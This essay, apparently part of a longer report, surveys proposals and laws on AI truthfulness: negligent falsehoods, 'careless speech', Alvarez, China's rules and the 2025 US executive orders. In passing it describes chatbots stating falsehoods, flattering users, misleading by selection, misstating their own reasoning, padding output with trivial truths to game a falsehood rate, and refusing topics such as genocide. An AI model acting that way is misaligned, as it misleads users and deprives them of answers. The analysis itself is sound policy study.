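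The comparison can also use numbers. The evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the claim about the hats might score 0.1 from the evaluators and 0.2 from the benchmark, which would make it negligent. An error that only a leading specialist could spot might score 0.1 from the evaluators but 0.8 from the benchmark, so the company would not be at fault. The benchmark is set independently of the ability of the system that made the statement, so that companies cannot escape the rule by using a weak one. The standard rises as the benchmark systems improve.

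Penalties would rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood. One option is to count each statement as (1 − accuracy)<sup>*a*</sup>. One complete falsehood would then count as much as two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 if *a* is 1, or eight of them if *a* is 3.

Two kinds of body would apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Either could be a public agency, an industry body or something decentralised like Wikipedia. Certifiers would struggle to find rare errors, since detecting a negligent falsehood that occurs once in a thousand answers takes thousands of test questions. The system might also behave differently with real users. Adjudicators would see real conversations, but only if somebody had recorded them.

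Truthfulness is easier to check than honesty, and a rule requiring it is harder for companies to evade. Evans and colleagues compare an AI service to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that others at the company know to be false. A service may consist of several models that pass information to one another, and the one that talks to the customer may believe what it says. The company might not be violating an honesty rule in that case, but it could still be held responsible under a truthfulness rule. A developer could also evade an honesty rule by building a system whose beliefs nobody can read.

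### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry more about subtle errors than about obvious inventions. They define "careless speech" as an answer to a factual question that seems authoritative but has at least one of seven faults. The answer may contain a false statement, draw on a single school of thought, leave out vital context, express no uncertainty, give no sources, cite a text that doesn't support it, or summarize a cited text inaccurately.

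Wachter and colleagues are concerned with harm that builds up slowly. They compare it to the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of the site by translating English sentences word by word. Few readers were there to notice, and the site gave the impression that Scots is just English in a funny accent. ChatGPT made the same mistake when they asked it to answer in Scots in January 2024, and no Scots speaker could have sued over either case.

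Wachter and colleagues searched European law for an existing duty to tell the truth and found only partial ones. Human rights law protects even incorrect statements, and it mostly binds governments, not companies. Advertisers, scientists, schools and archives have some duties of accuracy. The EU AI Act's disclosure rule for chatbots doesn't require their answers to be true. European courts do let governments restrict businesses in the public interest. In *Deutsches Weintor* (2012), for example, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". The court thought the phrase incomplete even if correct, so the case offers some support for a duty that covers omissions.

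They consider a 2013 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice the most promising precedent. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "Scientology" and "fraud", although he had no connection with either. Google argued that the suggestions only reflected other people's searches. The court held that users expect suggestions to have some basis in fact, and that Google was responsible because its own software had produced them. But Google had to act only after someone complained, and the claim succeeded because the suggestions damaged his reputation. The Munich judgment on AI Overviews was stricter with Google in some respects, but it too protected identifiable businesses from damaging claims, so neither ruling would cover a careless summary of Scottish history.

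Wachter and colleagues want new legislation that obliges providers of language models to minimise careless speech. According to the University of Oxford (2024), providers would have to be open about training data and fine-tuning, and build fact checks and confidence scores into answers. A regulator could check most of this without ruling on whether any particular answer was true. But a company could meet every requirement and still run an inaccurate chatbot. Confidence scores, for instance, help users only if they are calibrated.

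The table applies the two definitions to the kinds of untruthfulness that existing law mostly misses.

| Kind of untruthfulness | Negligent falsehoods | Careless speech |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about history, the dead or voting | Covered | Covered |
| One-sided selection of true facts | Not covered | Covered |
| Confident guess that is right | Not covered | Covered |
| False account of the model's reasoning | Covered, but hard to check | Covered, but hard to check |
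| Flattery | Covered only if it includes a false statement | Covered only if the question calls for facts |

Careless speech covers more because its definition includes omissions and misplaced confidence. This also makes it harder to judge, since almost any short answer leaves out something an expert would call vital.

### Lost answers

A duty of truthfulness could produce a chatbot that seldom answers. Evans and colleagues accept this and say that developers must also aim for useful answers, but their standard does not enforce that aim. If falsehoods were measured as a share of all statements, a system that made ten false claims in every thousand could halve its rate by adding a thousand trivial truths such as "Paris is in France".

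Evans and colleagues would also let a system state nearly anything with a suitable caveat. It could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Companies might respond by attaching caveats to everything, but Evans and colleagues expect users to find this irritating and choose a system that adds fewer. That seems plausible for caveats inside an answer, but not for a standard notice under the chat window, so an adjudicator would have to ignore such notices.

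Wachter and colleagues consider refusals dangerous. A model that refuses to discuss genocide, for example, may help erase it from public memory. But their proposal could encourage refusals, because declining to answer is one way to avoid giving a careless answer.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) reject both blanket immunity and broad liability. They want courts to consider which designs a ruling would encourage. In one of their examples, ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a co-author, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The error may have arisen because he writes about trade secrets. A developer could try to prevent such errors by limiting the system to quotations, having it search for documents first, or training it to decline when it does not know. A rule against every falsehood encourages companies to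 choose quotation or silence, their safest options. Under a targeted rule, courts could instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps against a known type of error, such as invented crimes.

This approach would preserve more useful answers than a general duty, but it would leave open most of the gaps in the table. Henderson and colleagues analyse harms that the law already recognises: defamation, wrongful death and speech that forms part of a crime.

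### Proving what a model believed

Under a truthfulness standard, an adjudicator doesn't have to establish what a model believed, but the standard misses answers that mislead without stating anything false. Evans and colleagues suggest that a suspicious user could ask, "Would independent auditors judge that you misled me in the last three minutes?" If such auditors existed and had published enough decisions, the answer could be checked. A system that had been selective with the truth would then have to admit it, refuse to answer or state an outright falsehood. The method doesn't help users who suspect nothing, and they are the easiest to deceive.

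Evans and colleagues also concede that statements a system makes about itself, such as why it recommended a pension plan, are hard to evaluate without tools that can read its internal workings. Since they wrote in 2021, the MASK benchmark and probes of a model's internal activity have begun to offer some evidence of what a model believes. These methods need many runs of the same model, or access to its internals, and they can be wrong about any single answer. They therefore suit a certifier, who can test a model at length before its release, much better than an adjudicator with a record of one conversation. Evans and colleagues suggest that certifiers also test for honesty, and a duty of honesty now looks more practical than it did in 2021.

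### Lies that harm nobody

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to a general duty of truthfulness is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). At his first public meeting as a member of a California water board, Xavier Alvarez falsely claimed to have received the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made this lie a crime, though he apparently wanted only respect. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three.

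Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six justices in the majority, held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. He reasoned that if the government could punish Alvarez's lie, it could make false statements a crime on an endless list of other subjects. He also thought public ridicule had been an adequate response to the lie.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but would have accepted a narrower law. He pointed out that laws against falsehood nearly always require more than a false statement. Fraud requires reliance and injury, perjury requires materiality, and defamation requires the kind of statement that harms someone's reputation. Without such limits, prosecutors could pursue a pacifist who lied about being a war hero and ignore political allies who did the same.

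The requirements Breyer listed are much the same as those that shield so much chatbot dishonesty from liability. American lawmakers therefore cannot simply remove them, at least for human speakers. Hudson (2009) notes in *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, an encyclopedia entry with later updates, that Congress passed a new Stolen Valor Act in 2013, which covers only people who lie to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

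Whether *Alvarez* protects a chatbot's output is an open question. The law professor Peter Salib argues that the output is not protected speech, because it does not express a message that the developer or anyone else intended. Eugene Volokh, Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that the First Amendment generally does protect it, largely because users have a right to receive information. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did not settle the question. Evans and colleagues think that society has less reason to protect a machine's freedom to lie than a person's, and that their standard would not restrict human speech.

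That reply deals with only part of the problem. Breyer thought some human lies are valuable because they protect privacy or spare someone embarrassment, and a chatbot has no privacy or embarrassment of its own. But the fear that officials will choose which falsehoods to punish applies to chatbots as well as people, and users lose true answers if companies become too frightened to give them.

The subject of the statement would probably matter too. Breyer saw less danger in laws about easily verifiable facts than in laws about history, religion or the social sciences. A statute penalising chatbots for giving wrong polling dates would have a much better chance in court than a ban on careless speech, which is aimed largely at history and scholarship.

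### Official standards of truth

A general duty of truthfulness requires someone to decide which statements are false, which gives others a reason to seek control over those decisions. Evans and colleagues fear that politicians could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose early mistakes would shape later rulings. They suggest having several evaluating bodies, keeping decisions open to revision, and treating it as a warning sign if an opinion is banned even when heavily caveated. Wachter and colleagues also insist that no single public or private body should decide what is true.

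China has come close to imposing a general duty of truthfulness. In April 2023 its internet regulator proposed that AI-generated content must be "true and accurate". The final rules, published that July, require providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. They also require the content to uphold "core socialist values".

The United States adopted an official standard for a narrower purpose in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as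 DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output. The order allows for technical limits and makes exceptions for national security systems.

The administration argues that taxpayers should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, a change that people of any political view could call inaccurate. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A company that dislikes the standard can decline to sell to the government.

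Critics object that the order names one ideology as an example of bias and leaves officials to identify others. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compared the order to China's state-driven approach and warned that it encourages companies to censor their own chatbots. A company that sells much the same model to everyone might also change it for private customers.

The order attaches a cost to untruthfulness by requiring contracts to make the vendor pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract over a breach the vendor failed to fix. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

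The second order, of 11 December 2025, led to the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy. It directed the agency to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs". The apparent logic, as DLA Piper (2025) explains it, is that a company would be deceiving consumers if it obeyed a state law that forced it to give them untrue answers. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. The department would flag these for a Justice Department task force that can challenge them in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm.

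The likely targets include laws against discrimination by algorithms. The law firm ZwillGen calls this a notable reversal, because the FTC had warned companies that biased algorithms could create legal liability.

The two sides disagree about what a truthful output is. Suppose a model predicts that an applicant has a 30% chance of defaulting on a loan, and a state requires the lender to adjust the model because its scores disadvantage one ethnic group. A supporter of the December order would say that the adjustment replaces an accurate prediction with a false one. A supporter of the state law might answer that the model learned from decades of unfair lending, so its prediction was never accurate. The applicant's loan outcome cannot settle this, since a 30% risk is compatible with either repayment or default. Lenders could compare predictions with repayments across many loans, but they have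 no repayment records for applicants they rejected.

The December order gave the FTC until 11 March 2026, but the agency did not publish its proposal until July. Neither the proposal nor the order can cancel a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.
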